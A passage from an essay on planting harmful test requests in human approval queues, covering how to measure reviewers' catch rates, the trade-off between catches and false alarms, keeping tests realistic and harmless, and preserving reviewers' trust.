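These numbers make it hard to judge one reviewer. At one test per working day, a reviewer would need 20 weeks to complete 100, and their attention could change during that time. If they caught 16 of about 20 tests in a month, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from about 58% to 92%. A reviewer could therefore miss a strict monthly pass mark through bad luck.

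Ten reviewers could complete 200 tests in a month, but the result would describe the team as a whole and might hide one person who approves everything. The interval would also be wider than the formula suggests, because answers from the same person or to the same test tend to be similar. Giving a hundred people one test each, and varying the tests, provides more information about the team than giving one person a hundred tests.

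### Measuring attention without changing it

Tests have to be frequent to keep reviewers alert, but frequent tests are a poor measure of normal performance. Epping and colleagues recommend using separate sets of items for measurement and training. The measurement set should contain targets at the same rate as the real work, while the training set can contain more.

A company could measure performance in an approval queue with a few tests spread over a long period and many reviewers. It could then give a random half of the reviewers frequent tests with feedback as training. If that half also caught more of the rare measurement tests than the other half, the training would have worked. The measurement tests should include kinds of harm that the training doesn't, since Becker and colleagues found no benefit for a letter they never planted.

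The company also has to count refusals of harmless requests. A reviewer can pass every test by refusing everything, and one who fears a bad score may start refusing more requests.

### What the extra catches cost

Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 answers 200 decision requests a day, two of them harmful. Adding 20 harmful tests would raise the share of harmful requests from 1% to 10%. If the reviewer's criterion followed the formula from the earlier worked example, they would miss 3% of harmful requests instead of 26%, but would refuse 44% of harmless ones instead of 9%.

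That would stop about one more harmful action every two days but would also raise roughly 70 more false alarms a day. It would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least about 160 times as bad as a false alarm. Planted tests make reviewers act as if harm were more common than it is, which can make a reviewer who already had a sensible criterion too cautious. They are more useful for a reviewer who approves nearly everything out of habit.

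The false alarms would do less harm if a refusal led to a quick check instead of cancelling the action. The tests also take time. Twenty simple commands at half a minute each add ten minutes a day, while 20 payments at six minutes each add two hours.

### Tests that reviewers recognise

Reviewers may learn to spot the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic because the image is flawed or the scene is implausible, which could make the system less effective. A test request might similarly name a supplier the shop has never used, or always arrive at the same time of day. Reviewers would then catch the tests but still miss real harm, and the company would overestimate its protection.

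Real requests that caused problems would make more convincing tests if the company changed the names and amounts. It would have to keep replacing the tests, because reviewers remember unusual cases and may describe them to colleagues.

Reviewers who have learned to recognise tests might also assume that a forged invoice is one, and refuse it without warning the supplier or the security team. Revealing each test immediately after the reviewer answers, as airports do when an officer flags a fictional threat, would prevent this. If no such message appears, the reviewer should treat the request as real.

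A test must also be harmless if the reviewer approves it, as Anthropic's planted commands were. A planted payment, for example, should have no connection to the bank.

### Keeping reviewers' trust

Secret tests could make reviewers feel that their employer is trying to trick them, especially if a missed test affects their pay. They might then protect themselves by refusing requests, or put their effort into guessing which requests are tests. Telling them in advance that some requests are tests, but not which ones, would prevent the worst of these problems, and Chen and Howe's results suggest that the tests would still work.

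False feedback would be harder to justify. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about people's misses made them too ready to report cancer, reversing the usual low-prevalence effect. If reviewers found out that their employer had invented mistakes, they would stop trusting it and could no longer learn from its feedback. Accurate feedback on planted tests can also draw attention to misses.
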